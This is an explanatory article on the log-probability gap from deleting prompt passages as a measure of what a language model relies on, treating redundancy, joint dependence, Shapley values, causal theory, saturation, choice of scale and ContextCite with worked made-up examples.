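# Log-probability gaps under evidence removal as a measure of what a language model relies on

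## The measure and what "relying on an input" can mean

A language model's prompt often holds far more text than the answer needs. A search assistant, for instance, may place several web pages in the prompt along with the user's question and return only a sentence or two. To find out which pages mattered, researchers often remove one page and measure how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. That drop, on a logarithmic scale, is the log-probability gap. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes context attribution as the study of how removing parts of a prompt changes a model's output.

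People usually read the gap as a measure of what the model relied on. Whether that reading is fair depends on what "relied on" means, and it can mean at least three things.

### One question, three passages

Suppose someone asks when the library on Marlow Street opened. A search step retrieves a page of council history that gives the date as March 1931, a notice of the library's current opening hours, and a newspaper article about a reading room that the town added in May 1932. The model answers "In March 1931". (This is a made-up library with made-up probabilities, and each word counts as one token.)

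A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the prompt and on whatever it has written so far. Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a response and you have the probability of the whole response. These products become tiny for long answers, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

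log p(R | Q, C) = log p(r₁ | Q, C) + log p(r₂ | Q, C, r₁) + … + log p(rₘ | Q, C, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

Here Q is the question, C is the context (the retrieved passages), and r₁ to rₘ are the tokens of the response R. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

Now delete one piece of the context, s, and compute the sum again for the same response. The gap is the difference:

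gap(s) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use exactly this formula and let s be a sentence, a paragraph or a document. "Context unit" will serve as a general name for the block that someone removes. Leave-one-out means scoring each unit by removing it alone, with everything else left in place. For the library it gives:

| Prompt | "In" | "March" | "1931" | Whole response | Log-probability | Gap |
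| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three passages | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.648 | −0.43 | |
| Without the council history | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | −5.40 | 4.97 |
| Without the opening hours | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.648 | −0.43 | 0 |
| Without the newspaper article | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.778 | −0.25 | −0.18 |

Removing the council history makes the answer 144 times less probable (0.648 divided by 0.0045), which gives a gap of 4.97, the natural logarithm of 144. A positive gap means the unit was raising the probability of the answer. The opening hours have a gap of zero because the answer is just as probable without them. The newspaper article has a small negative gap because its "May 1932" was drawing some probability away from "March 1931", so deleting the article makes the answer more probable.

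After deleting a passage, the researcher feeds the model its original answer token by token and records the probability of each token, a procedure known as teacher forcing. Generating a new answer would add noise, because models usually sample their output. The new answer may differ from the old one by chance, and someone would then have to decide whether the two mean the same thing. Rescoring the original answer also detects shifts too small to change the text. Deleting the newspaper article, for example, would almost certainly leave the answer at "In March 1931", but the gap would still change.

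Removing evidence can lower the log-probability of a fixed answer even when the model would still give an answer with the same meaning. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for the related task of tracing an answer to training data. It distinguishes how the model's loss on a fixed answer (the negative log-probability) would change without a given training document from whether the model would then give an answer with a different meaning. Its example is the diameter of the moon, "3,475 kilometers". If removing a document turns the answer into "3,475,000 meters", the wording has changed but the fact has not. Similarly, deleting a line in a prompt that asks for kilometres may make the fixed answer much less probable, although the model would still give the right diameter.

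Another side effect of fixed scoring is that each token's probability depends on the earlier part of the response. Suppose the model wrote that the library opened in March 1931 and so turned 90 in 2021. Once "1931" is in the text, "2021" is easy to predict with or without the council history. A small gap for a late sentence may therefore mean only that an earlier sentence already contains the information. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores single statements inside a longer response this way, with the preceding text held fixed.

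Researchers also vary the formula. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies it to the recorded steps of AI agents and divides by the number of tokens in the response. This makes long and short responses comparable, but it also lowers the score of an input that affects only one decisive date in a long answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) removes one prompt word at a time and takes the absolute value of the averaged gap, because a change in either direction shows that the response is conditioned on the word. But without the sign, the score can't distinguish an input that supports the answer, like the council history, from one that points away from it, like the misleading newspaper article.

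### Where the measure came from

In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed explaining a classifier's prediction by hiding one attribute at a time. One of their scores, the "information difference", was already the log-probability of the predicted class with the attribute minus its log-probability without it. Their classifiers worked on tables of data, where a column can't simply be removed, so the method averages the prediction over the values the attribute could have taken, weighted by how common each value is (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018, *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*). Deleting evidence from a language model's prompt involves no such averaging.

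Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the approach to neural networks for language. They erased words, or single dimensions of the vectors that encode words, and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On film reviews, the top-ranked words were unsurprising ("masterpiece", "dreadful"). Some words had negative scores, meaning that erasing them made the correct label more likely. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review. Li and colleagues could use such cases to find words that mislead a model because they scored the *correct* label. The gap is now used to score the model's own answer, so a negative gap means that the unit worked against that answer, whether or not the answer was good.

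A few years later came the benchmark ERASER, which collects seven datasets in which people have marked the snippets of text, called rationales, that support each label. In introducing it, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for rationales that a model or an explanation method picks out:

comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the rationale)

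sufficiency = p(label | full text) − p(label | rationale alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the rationale weakens the model's prediction. For sufficiency, a *low* score is good, since the model then makes nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is closely related to the gap, while sufficiency comes from a different experiment that keeps the evidence and deletes everything around it.

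Both ERASER scores use probabilities rather than log-probabilities, which changes what counts as a big effect. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 is 0.10 in probability and 0.12 nats in log-probability. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 is only 0.018 in probability, but it is 2.3 nats, the same as any other tenfold drop.

Today researchers mostly apply the measure to passages and sentences in long prompts. The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation, since leave-one-out needs one run of the model on the full prompt and another for every unit. Liu and colleagues reduce the computation by, among other things, using a small model in place of a large one. Liaw and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how stable the model's output is, the number of runs can depend on the tolerated error and not on the length of the prompt. Understanding what a gap means becomes more important as estimates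 take less computation, because more people will have gaps to interpret.

### Explaining the model, or supporting the answer

An explanation can convince a reader without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be the worst case. They also argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because if people could tell how the model reached its prediction, they would not need the explanation.

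ERASER's results show that an explanation can match human markings better while picking out words that affect the prediction less. On its film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights (numbers inside the network that control how much one word's representation draws on another's) with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to predictions on many altered copies of the text. Attention agreed better with the human markings, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a precision-recall measure. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the prediction by 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention. LIME has an advantage on this test because it learns from altered text.

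Much of the gap's appeal is that it comes from the model's own probabilities and doesn't depend on human opinions about relevance. That alone does not make it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. They also expect that no method will be faithful in every case, and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input.

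Worledge and colleagues distinguish two ways of attributing an answer to a source. An attribution is *corroborative* if the source supports the answer, and *contributive* if the source was important in getting the model to produce it. Corroboration does not depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same answer from a different model. Worledge and colleagues defined contribution for training data, by comparison with a model trained without the source, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to prompts. If the model had said the library opened in May 1932, nothing in the three passages would corroborate it, but the newspaper article would very likely have contributed. The gap measures contribution, so it can be large for a passage that does not support the answer.

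A correct citation does not show that the model relied on the cited document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital and cites a document that says so. The model may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then attached the nearest document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output looks the same either way. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the Heath Ledger article. When Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article was still in the prompt.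 Their edit shows that a citation can follow surface wording, but it does not settle whether the name came from the article or from the weights.

### Three meanings of reliance

"Contributive" is still ambiguous, because a thing can contribute in more than one way. Suppose Nora is on a station platform and wants to know when the last train leaves. She puts on her glasses and reads 23:40 off the printed timetable. Her phone, which stays in her pocket, has the same timetable. What does her belief about the train rely on?

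Suppose a traveller wearing glasses reads a departure time from a printed timetable. The printed timetable is the *provenance* of her belief, but the belief has no *counterfactual dependence* on it, because if someone had torn it down, she would have found the same time on her phone. The phone has *sufficiency* because, with her glasses on, she could have formed the belief from it without the printed timetable, although she didn't use it. Her belief does depend counterfactually on her glasses, since she couldn't have read either timetable without them, but they weren't the source of the departure time.

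All of these have counterparts in a prompt. The phone can correspond to a second passage with the same date, or to stored knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training and can produce without the context. The glasses might correspond to a sentence establishing that "the library" means the one on Marlow Street. That sentence contains no date, but deleting it may sharply lower the probability of "March 1931", which gives the sentence a large gap.

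The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 to analyse causation through counterfactual dependence, and later adapted the idea to chancy events. On that version, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), one event depends on another if its chance would have been much lower had the other not occurred. If the two events are a model's answer and the presence of a passage in its input, this is very nearly the log-probability gap. Lewis also saw that one event can cause another without the second depending on the first. In one example, two assassins aim at a dictator. The first shoots and kills him, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. If the first had not acted, the second would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway.

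Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and *production*, where production means actually bringing an event about. Provenance is a kind of production. The distinction also matters in practice. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes an automated decision about an applicant, Alice, whose gender settles the outcome before any credit check takes place. If her credit record would have led to the same outcome, a test that only deletes her gender will show no effect, even though this is the case where an auditor would most want to find one.

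*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) proposes one repair, which is to look for dependence after setting the backup aside. It grants that someone must first define "setting aside." This is easy in Nora's case, where we can take away the phone and then tear down the timetable. In a prompt, we can easily delete a backup that is another passage, but if the backup is the model's stored knowledge, the prompt contains nothing to delete.

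The literature does not always separate these questions. Liaw and colleagues define context attribution by what removal does to the output, which is dependence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define it as finding the parts of the context that *led* the model to a statement, which sounds more like provenance, but they evaluate their answers by removal. Other work uses the gap to judge provenance. One procedure in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative gaps to zero, then calculates each of the k units' share of the total. A unit with at least 1/k of the total counts as support from the context, and a unit with less counts as covered mainly by the model's weights. This works for the library example, where the council history gets the whole total. But for Nora's belief, the printed timetable would score zero, and the procedure would find that she already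 knew the time.

Sufficiency can be tested directly by giving the model only the question and the council history, then checking whether "In March 1931" keeps its probability. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) similarly defines a sufficient set of inputs as one that preserves the model's output. Provenance has no equally simple test, because two models could respond alike to every deletion and still get the answer from different places. The gap by definition measures counterfactual dependence for the particular deletion made, but we need evidence of how well it approximates sufficiency and provenance.

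## What the formula alone implies: redundancy, joint dependence and saturation

Some of the ways a gap can mislead follow from the formula alone. Two passages and a few made-up probabilities are enough to show them, without running a language model.

### Two passages with the same date

Suppose the search for the Marlow Street library's opening date finds it in two places, the council history (passage A) and the library's website (passage B). With neither passage in the prompt, the model has to guess, and it gives "In March 1931" a probability of 0.02. The probability is 0.95 with either passage alone and 0.97 with both.

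Deleting only A lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.95, a gap of ln(0.97 / 0.95), or about 0.02 nats. Deleting only B gives the same gap. Deleting both lowers the probability to 0.02, a gap of ln(0.97 / 0.02), or 3.88 nats. The two leave-one-out gaps add up to about 1% of the gap from deleting both, so each passage looks almost unnecessary when tested alone.

Someone who wants a shorter prompt can safely drop either passage, but might wrongly drop both because each gap is small. A cut-off for relevance can lead to the same mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat a source as relevant only when deleting it at least halves or doubles the response's probability, a change of 0.69 nats in log-probability, and neither passage here would qualify. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an example of this failure in choosing which passages to keep, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution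 Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it for teams of AI agents, where removing one agent changes little if a clone can do its work. The model's stored knowledge can also make passage A redundant, as passage B does here.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) consider the near-zero score for redundant text desirable. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, they propose a score that measures how much information a context unit carries about the model's output once the rest of the context is known, so redundant text gets nothing. They worry that repetition can look like agreement among independent sources, and that an attacker could make a malicious instruction seem more important by repeating it.

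They illustrate the idea with a person asking the way to a café. A and B both say to turn left, C says to take the second right, and the person turns left. They argue that a good explanation would mainly credit A and give B almost no credit. But they also prove that two exact copies both score zero, so if B repeats A word for word, nobody gets credit for the left turn. They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. An exact copy is a counterexample, because adding it lowers the original's score from positive to zero. Such a score can help find text that adds nothing new, but it can't identify what the answer relied on.

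### Two passages that the answer needs together

In a variant of this example, the council history says only that the library opened in the same month as the town's railway station, and a page about the railway says that the station opened in March 1931. Either page alone is nearly useless, so we assume the answer has probability 0.03 with one page, and still 0.02 with neither and 0.97 with both.

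Each leave-one-out gap is now ln(0.97 / 0.03), or 3.48 nats. The two add up to 6.95, although deleting both passages lowers the log-probability by only 3.88, as before. Treating the gaps as shares of that 3.88 would attribute 90% of it to each passage.

Joint dependence is less dangerous than redundancy because both passages show up as important, but the amounts are wrong. If one answer depends on a chain of five facts and another on a single fact, the chain may produce five large gaps. Adding them up would make the model seem to rely on its context five times as much for the first answer as for the second.

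### Why averaging doesn't settle it

A popular fix is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here, passages are added one at a time to an empty context. A passage's Shapley value is the rise in log-probability when it is added, averaged over every possible order of the passages.

Two passages can be added in two orders. When either passage is enough, A adds 3.86 nats when added first (from 0.02 to 0.95) and 0.02 when added second, for an average of 1.94. When the answer needs both, A adds 0.41 when added first (from 0.02 to 0.03) and 3.48 when added second, so the average is again 1.94.

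| Quantity, in nats | Either passage is enough | The answer needs both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap from deleting one passage | 0.02 | 3.48 |
| Sum of the two single gaps | 0.04 | 6.95 |
| Gap from deleting both | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Gain from adding one passage to an empty context | 3.86 | 0.41 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Interaction | −3.84 | 3.07 |

The Shapley values correct the totals, adding up to 3.88 in both columns, and they give credit to redundant passages. But they don't show whether a user can safely delete a passage or would lose the answer by doing so.

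The two passages are interchangeable within each column, and the total is 3.88 in both. Any method that treats interchangeable passages alike and makes the scores add up to the total must therefore give each passage 1.94 in both columns, so its scores cannot distinguish the columns.

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes a similar point about two AI models with identical responses. It supposes that either model alone is worth 1, both together are worth 1, and having neither is worth 0. Each model gets a positive Shapley value (½ here) even though the other could replace it. The paper treats this as a defect because it aims to find models that are not replaceable, but the same property might suit someone who wants to pay both suppliers.

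The last row of the table does separate the columns. The interaction between A and B is

log p(both) − log p(A alone) − log p(B alone) + log p(neither)

The interaction also equals the sum of the two single gaps minus the gap for deleting both. If it is negative, the passages overlap; if it is positive, each contributes more when the other is present. If it is zero, their effects add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a response about the weather in Antarctica for which removing the two main sources together changes the log-odds by close to the sum of the effects of removing each.

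Measuring the interaction between two passages takes only one more model run than leave-one-out, the run with neither passage. Interactions among more passages are harder to detect. Suppose three pages all give the opening date. Deleting any one or two of them does nothing, so a researcher who tests every pair against the full prompt will conclude that the pages don't matter. The effect appears only when all three are deleted. Ten passages have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible subsets, and few people will run every subset.

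Deleting the whole context at once is a partial check for redundancy that takes little compute. If the deletion lowers the log-probability by far more than the sum of the single gaps, the context must contain some redundancy. Redundancy can also exist without this larger drop, because an overlapping pair in one part of the prompt can offset a pair that works jointly in another.

### Fires with two causes

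Philosophers call an effect with two sufficient causes *overdetermined*. Such effects have long been a problem for accounts of causation based on counterfactual dependence, which lawyers check with the but-for test.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2013) imagine two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest. In one version either match alone would burn the forest down, and in the other both are needed. These versions have the same structure as the two library cases. When either match is enough, neither arsonist is a cause under the but-for test, which is hard to accept because someone did burn the forest down.

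Their solution is to look for dependence under a *contingency*, meaning a change to the rest of the situation. Suppose the second arsonist had never lit his match. The fire would then have depended on the first arsonist, which is enough to make his match a cause. Stated more fully, the definition has three conditions:

- The candidate cause and the effect both actually happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables under which the effect would disappear without the candidate. With the candidate in place, the effect has to survive the move to that setting, even if other variables in the causal process go back to their actual values.
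- The candidate contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "lighting the match and sneezing" would count as a cause of the fire.

For a prompt, this would mean deleting passage B and then measuring the effect of deleting A as well. The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.02, a gap of 3.86 nats instead of 0.02 nats. By symmetry, B gets the same result. Both passages now qualify as causes of the answer, as they should, but they also both qualify when the answer needs both of them, so a yes-or-no result still doesn't distinguish redundancy from joint dependence.

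Allowing contingencies can also identify too many causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a prisoner who faces two gunmen, B and C. B can kill him only with a gun that A has loaded, while C needs no help. A loads the gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. Similarly, a test on a prompt could credit the sentence about the railway station after *adding* a station date that the prompt never contained. A removal test that only deletes text avoids this.

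Halpern's revised definition allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values, and it distinguishes the two kinds of fire. If either of two events is enough to start the fire, the pair is a cause and each event is only part of one. If the fire needs both events, each is a cause by itself. Applying the definition to a prompt, with only the passages and the answer as variables, amounts to finding the smallest sets of passages whose joint deletion destroys the answer. This gives the single set {A, B} for the two pages with the same date, and the two sets {A} and {B} for the railway puzzle.

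*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) gives a graded version, defining a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the effect depended on it. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters would have to switch sides before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. A passage with one duplicate gets 1/2, a passage with two duplicates gets 1/3, and each page in the railway puzzle gets 1. Unlike the Shapley value, the degree of responsibility distinguishes cases where either passage is enough from cases where the answer needs both.

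However, it may require searching a great many sets of passages. The definitions also need a yes-or-no effect, so someone has to choose the probability below which an answer counts as lost. For the library, any threshold between 0.03 and 0.95 would do, but real probabilities won't always be so far apart.

A more basic limit concerns where the answer came from. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the only variables are who throws and whether the bottle breaks, the two throws play the same role, and Halpern and Pearl's definition counts both as causes. To single out Suzy's throw, they have to add variables for whose rock hits.

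Deleting passages and rescoring the answer gives the simpler kind of description, which includes only the passages and the answer. It leaves out the variable inside the network that would show which page the model copied the date from, which corresponds to whose rock hit the bottle.

### An impossibility theorem, and what it covers

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) examines whether scores for a model's individual inputs, or features, can show how the model behaves, for example whether its output would change if a given feature changed. It proves that for a large class of methods, the scores can fail to do better than random guessing. People sometimes cite this result as proof that attribution scores can't work.

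The method has to be *complete*, meaning that its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline set of inputs. It also has to be *linear*, meaning that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. The theorem also requires features that are continuous or at least take more than a few values, and a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Bilodeau and colleagues name two well-known methods that are complete and linear. SHAP is based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

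Leave-one-out is linear as long as the output scale stays fixed, but it isn't complete. In the library example, the single gaps add up to 0.04 or 6.95 when the total is 3.88. The theorem therefore doesn't cover leave-one-out. As it stands, the theorem doesn't cover Shapley values for whole passages either, because a passage has only two values, in the prompt or out of it, and the theorem requires more.

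The fact that the theorem does not cover leave-one-out is little reason to prefer it. With ten passages, leave-one-out uses only 11 of the 1,024 possible prompts: the full prompt and the ten that each omit one passage. Two models that agree on those 11 prompts will get the same scores, whatever they do on the other 1,013. One model's log-probability for the answer might fall sharply when two particular passages are removed together, while the other's stays the same. Liaw and colleagues warn that heuristic approximations to leave-one-out can fail when parts of the context interact nonlinearly, but even the exact scores contain no information about joint deletions.

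*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a different impossibility result for much simpler functions. A single group of correlated features is enough to make accurate scores for individual features impossible. The paper also shows that scores for *groups* of features can be accurate, which fits the library example. The statement "these two pages together are worth 3.88 nats" is true and useful, and the difficulty arises only in dividing the 3.88 nats between them.

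Bilodeau and colleagues also show that when someone can say exactly what they want to know about a model, running it repeatedly on the relevant inputs can beat the more elaborate methods. Leave-one-out is already that kind of direct test if they want to know whether an answer will survive deleting passage A. If they want to know whether it will survive deleting everything that mentions the date, the direct test is to delete all of that text together.

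### When the answer is nearly certain

The remaining problems come from the logarithm, so they arise even with a single passage. Suppose deleting a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.999 to 0.99. The chance of a different response rises tenfold, from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, but the gap is only 0.009 nats, which most people would ignore.

Log-odds show that change. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so they compare the answer with everything else the model might have written. Here they fall from 6.91 to 4.60, a drop of 2.31. The same drop from a probability of 0.5 would lower the probability to 0.09, a gap of 1.71 nats. The odds change by the same factor in both cases, but the second gap is about 190 times as large as the first.

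If p is the probability of the answer and z is its log-odds, then ln p changes at a rate of 1 − p per unit of z. A small shift in the log-odds therefore changes the log-probability by half as much at p = 0.5, but by only a thousandth as much at p = 0.999. This is called saturation, and it means that more support can hardly raise the log-probability of an answer that is already almost certain. Redundancy and saturation often occur together, because a second good passage is usually added when the first has already pushed the probability close to 1.

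Saturation also affects large gaps. The gap is a difference between two surprisals, where the surprisal of an answer is −log p:

gap(s) = surprisal without s − surprisal with the full prompt

When the full prompt makes the answer nearly certain, the second term is close to zero. At a probability of 0.97, for example, it is only 0.03 nats. The gap is then nearly equal to the surprisal of the answer without the passage, so it almost entirely measures how well the model could predict the answer from the rest of the prompt.

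Given the council history, a model might answer two questions about it correctly, each with probability 0.99. The first asks whether the library opened before 1950. Without the history, the model might say yes with probability 0.5, which makes the gap 0.68 nats. The second asks for the exact date. Without the history, the right date might have probability 0.001, which makes the gap 6.90 nats. The second gap is about ten times as large because dates are harder to guess than yes or no, so it doesn't imply that the model used the history ten times as much for the date.

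This makes it risky to compare gaps across questions, or across models with different background knowledge. Comparing the gaps of passages within a single response is safer because the full-prompt term is the same for every passage, so the passage with the largest gap is always the one whose removal leaves the answer least probable.

### Choosing a scale

Since log-probability squeezes changes near 1, it is tempting to use another scale. The main candidates are plain probability, log-odds, and the margin over the best rival answer. The first two compare with log-probability as follows:

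| Change in the answer's probability | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 to 0.09 | 0.41 | 1.71 | 2.31 |
| 0.97 to 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.88 | 7.37 |
| 0.000001 to 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

The bottom row shows the opposite problem to saturation. The answer's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, which is the largest change in log-probability in the table, but the model wouldn't give the answer at either probability. Using log-odds doesn't fix this, because at low probabilities they are almost the same as log-probabilities.

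That fault matters most when researchers score an answer that the model didn't produce, such as the correct answer to a question it got wrong, but it can also affect the model's own answer. Suppose the answer is nearly certain at first, but its probability falls to 1 in 10,000 without passage A and 1 in 10 million without passage B. The gaps are 9.2 and 16.1 nats. Either deletion makes the answer very unlikely, so it is hard to see how the extra 6.9 nats reflect greater reliance on B. A few such cases can outweigh all the others in an average over many questions. Plain probability doesn't have this problem because no drop can exceed 1.

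Log-odds have their own drawback near certainty, where they depend heavily on the last thousandth of probability. That thousandth may belong to other wordings of the same answer, such as "March, 1931" with a comma or "It opened in March 1931", rather than to rival answers. A deletion that slightly changes the probability of a comma could then look like a loss of evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them an awkward target for a linear model.

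These three scales rank single deletions within one response in the same order, because each increases with the probability of the answer. The choice of scale matters when someone adds scores, averages them over questions, sets a threshold or computes an interaction.

The same probabilities can even give interactions of opposite sign on different scales. If either passage alone in the two-passage example gives the answer a probability of 0.30, the interaction in log-probability is −1.53, which suggests that the passages overlap. In log-odds it is +1.28, which suggests that they work jointly, and in plain probability it is +0.39. The original cases, where either passage alone gives 0.95 or 0.03, are extreme enough that each keeps the same sign on all three scales. In between, the sign can depend on the scale, which researchers may choose for convenience. A claim that two passages are redundant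 is therefore incomplete without the scale.

The margin is different in kind because it depends on *which* other answers gain probability. *When Evidence Vanishes* (Lan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses it for medical questions about images. Their margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong option, and they measure how far it falls when they mask the relevant part of the image. The strongest wrong option may change after masking. With only two options, the margin is the log-odds.

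Suppose the year "1931" has a probability of 0.40 and its closest rival, "1932", has 0.35. The margin, which is the log-probability of "1931" minus that of its closest rival, is 0.13 nats. Deleting a passage lowers "1931" to 0.30, so the gap is 0.29 nats. If the lost probability scatters over many years and no rival has more than 0.10, the margin rises to at least 1.10, and "1931" is still clearly the most likely year. If "1932" climbs to 0.65 instead, the margin falls to −0.77 and the wrong year becomes the most likely. The gap and the drop in log-odds are the same in both cases.

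A margin can also change while the chosen answer stays the same. Lan and colleagues compared two ways of training a small model to answer questions about retinal images. The first trained it to imitate a larger model's answers on intact images. The second also trained its margin to fall when the relevant region was masked, as the larger model's does. Accuracy on intact images differed by only 0.11 percentage points. But for questions where the lesion was present, masking it lowered the margin by 2.023 with the extra training and by 0.786 without it, after subtracting the effect of masking a random region of the same size.

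Free text doesn't come with a list of rival answers, as multiple-choice questions do, and the most probable alternative to "In March 1931" may well be "March 1931". A researcher who wants a margin for free text therefore has to decide which alternatives count as different answers. For short factual answers, where that decision is easy, reporting the two raw probabilities and the best rival seems better than any single number, because readers can then calculate whichever scale they need.

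### Wording and content in long answers

The gap adds up the changes in log-probability over every token in the response, however little a token contributes to the meaning. Suppose the council history and the website both give the date, but only the history says that the library "threw open its doors". The model replies, "The library threw open its doors in March 1931." Deleting the history hardly changes the probability of the date, which is still on the website, but it makes the phrase much less likely.

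The two effects separate exactly. Take all the responses that mean the same as the original. The probability of the original response is the probability of giving *any* response with that meaning, multiplied by the probability of choosing this wording for it. After taking logarithms:

gap = loss of the meaning + loss of the wording

Suppose removing the evidence lowers the probability of a response with the right meaning from 0.97 to 0.95, and lowers the probability of this exact wording, given that meaning, from 0.60 to 0.003. The change in meaning adds 0.02 nats to the gap and the change in wording adds 5.30, so nearly all of the 5.32-nat gap comes from the wording.

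A change in the probability of the wording can also hide a real loss. Suppose deleting a passage lowers the probability of the right meaning from 0.95 to 0.095, but raises the probability of the original wording, given that meaning, from 0.05 to 0.50 because the wording is closer to the model's default style. The response has a probability of 0.0475 both before and after, so the gap is zero even though the model is ten times less likely to get the fact right.

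Length makes this worse because small stylistic shifts add up. If each of 150 tokens loses 0.02 nats of log-probability, the total is 3 nats. That is more than the 2.2 nats lost when the probability of a single decisive year falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't help, since it shrinks both effects by the same factor.

Scoring only the words that carry the fact, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method can, is better. If only "March 1931" were scored, with "The library threw open its doors in" held fixed, the gap from deleting the history would return to about 0.02 nats. This works here because the earlier words don't reveal the date and the fact occupies two neighbouring words. When an answer spreads its content over a paragraph, the alternative is to estimate the probability of the meaning itself, by sampling many responses with and without the passage and judging which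 agree with the original. But this brings back the sampling noise and the judgements about meaning that fixed scoring was supposed to avoid.

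## Tests that score removal methods by further removal

Because leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every context unit, most published methods are designed to get similar information from fewer runs. Their developers usually test them by deleting more text and checking whether the scores predict the drop in the model's log-probabilities. This is a sensible way to test an approximation, but it can't show much about where an answer came from.

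### Estimating many effects from a few deletions

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many sentences at once. It works as follows:

1. Flip a fair coin for each sentence in the context, and delete the sentences that come up tails.
2. Run the model on the remaining text and record the log-odds of the original response.
3. Repeat with new coin flips. The smallest version they tested does this 32 times.
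4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the log-odds from which sentences remained.
5. Use each sentence's coefficient as its score.

In one example the context had 98 sentences, and 32 runs were enough for a good fit. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 observations, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total absolute size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works when only a few sentences matter. If k of the d sentences matter, a known result on sparse regression implies that the number of runs need only grow in proportion to k log d. With k unchanged, going from 98 sentences to about 9,600 would only double the number of runs needed.

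When Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, they found that usually only a few had a sizeable effect on a given statement. The assumption is less secure for single words, where ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less well, perhaps because a statement depends on many words or because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

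A ContextCite score is roughly the average effect of a sentence when about half of the others are missing, so it is not quite an estimate of the leave-one-out gap. This helps when evidence is redundant. If two pages give the library's opening date, the other page is missing in about half of the runs for each, so both can get large scores even though their leave-one-out scores are close to zero.

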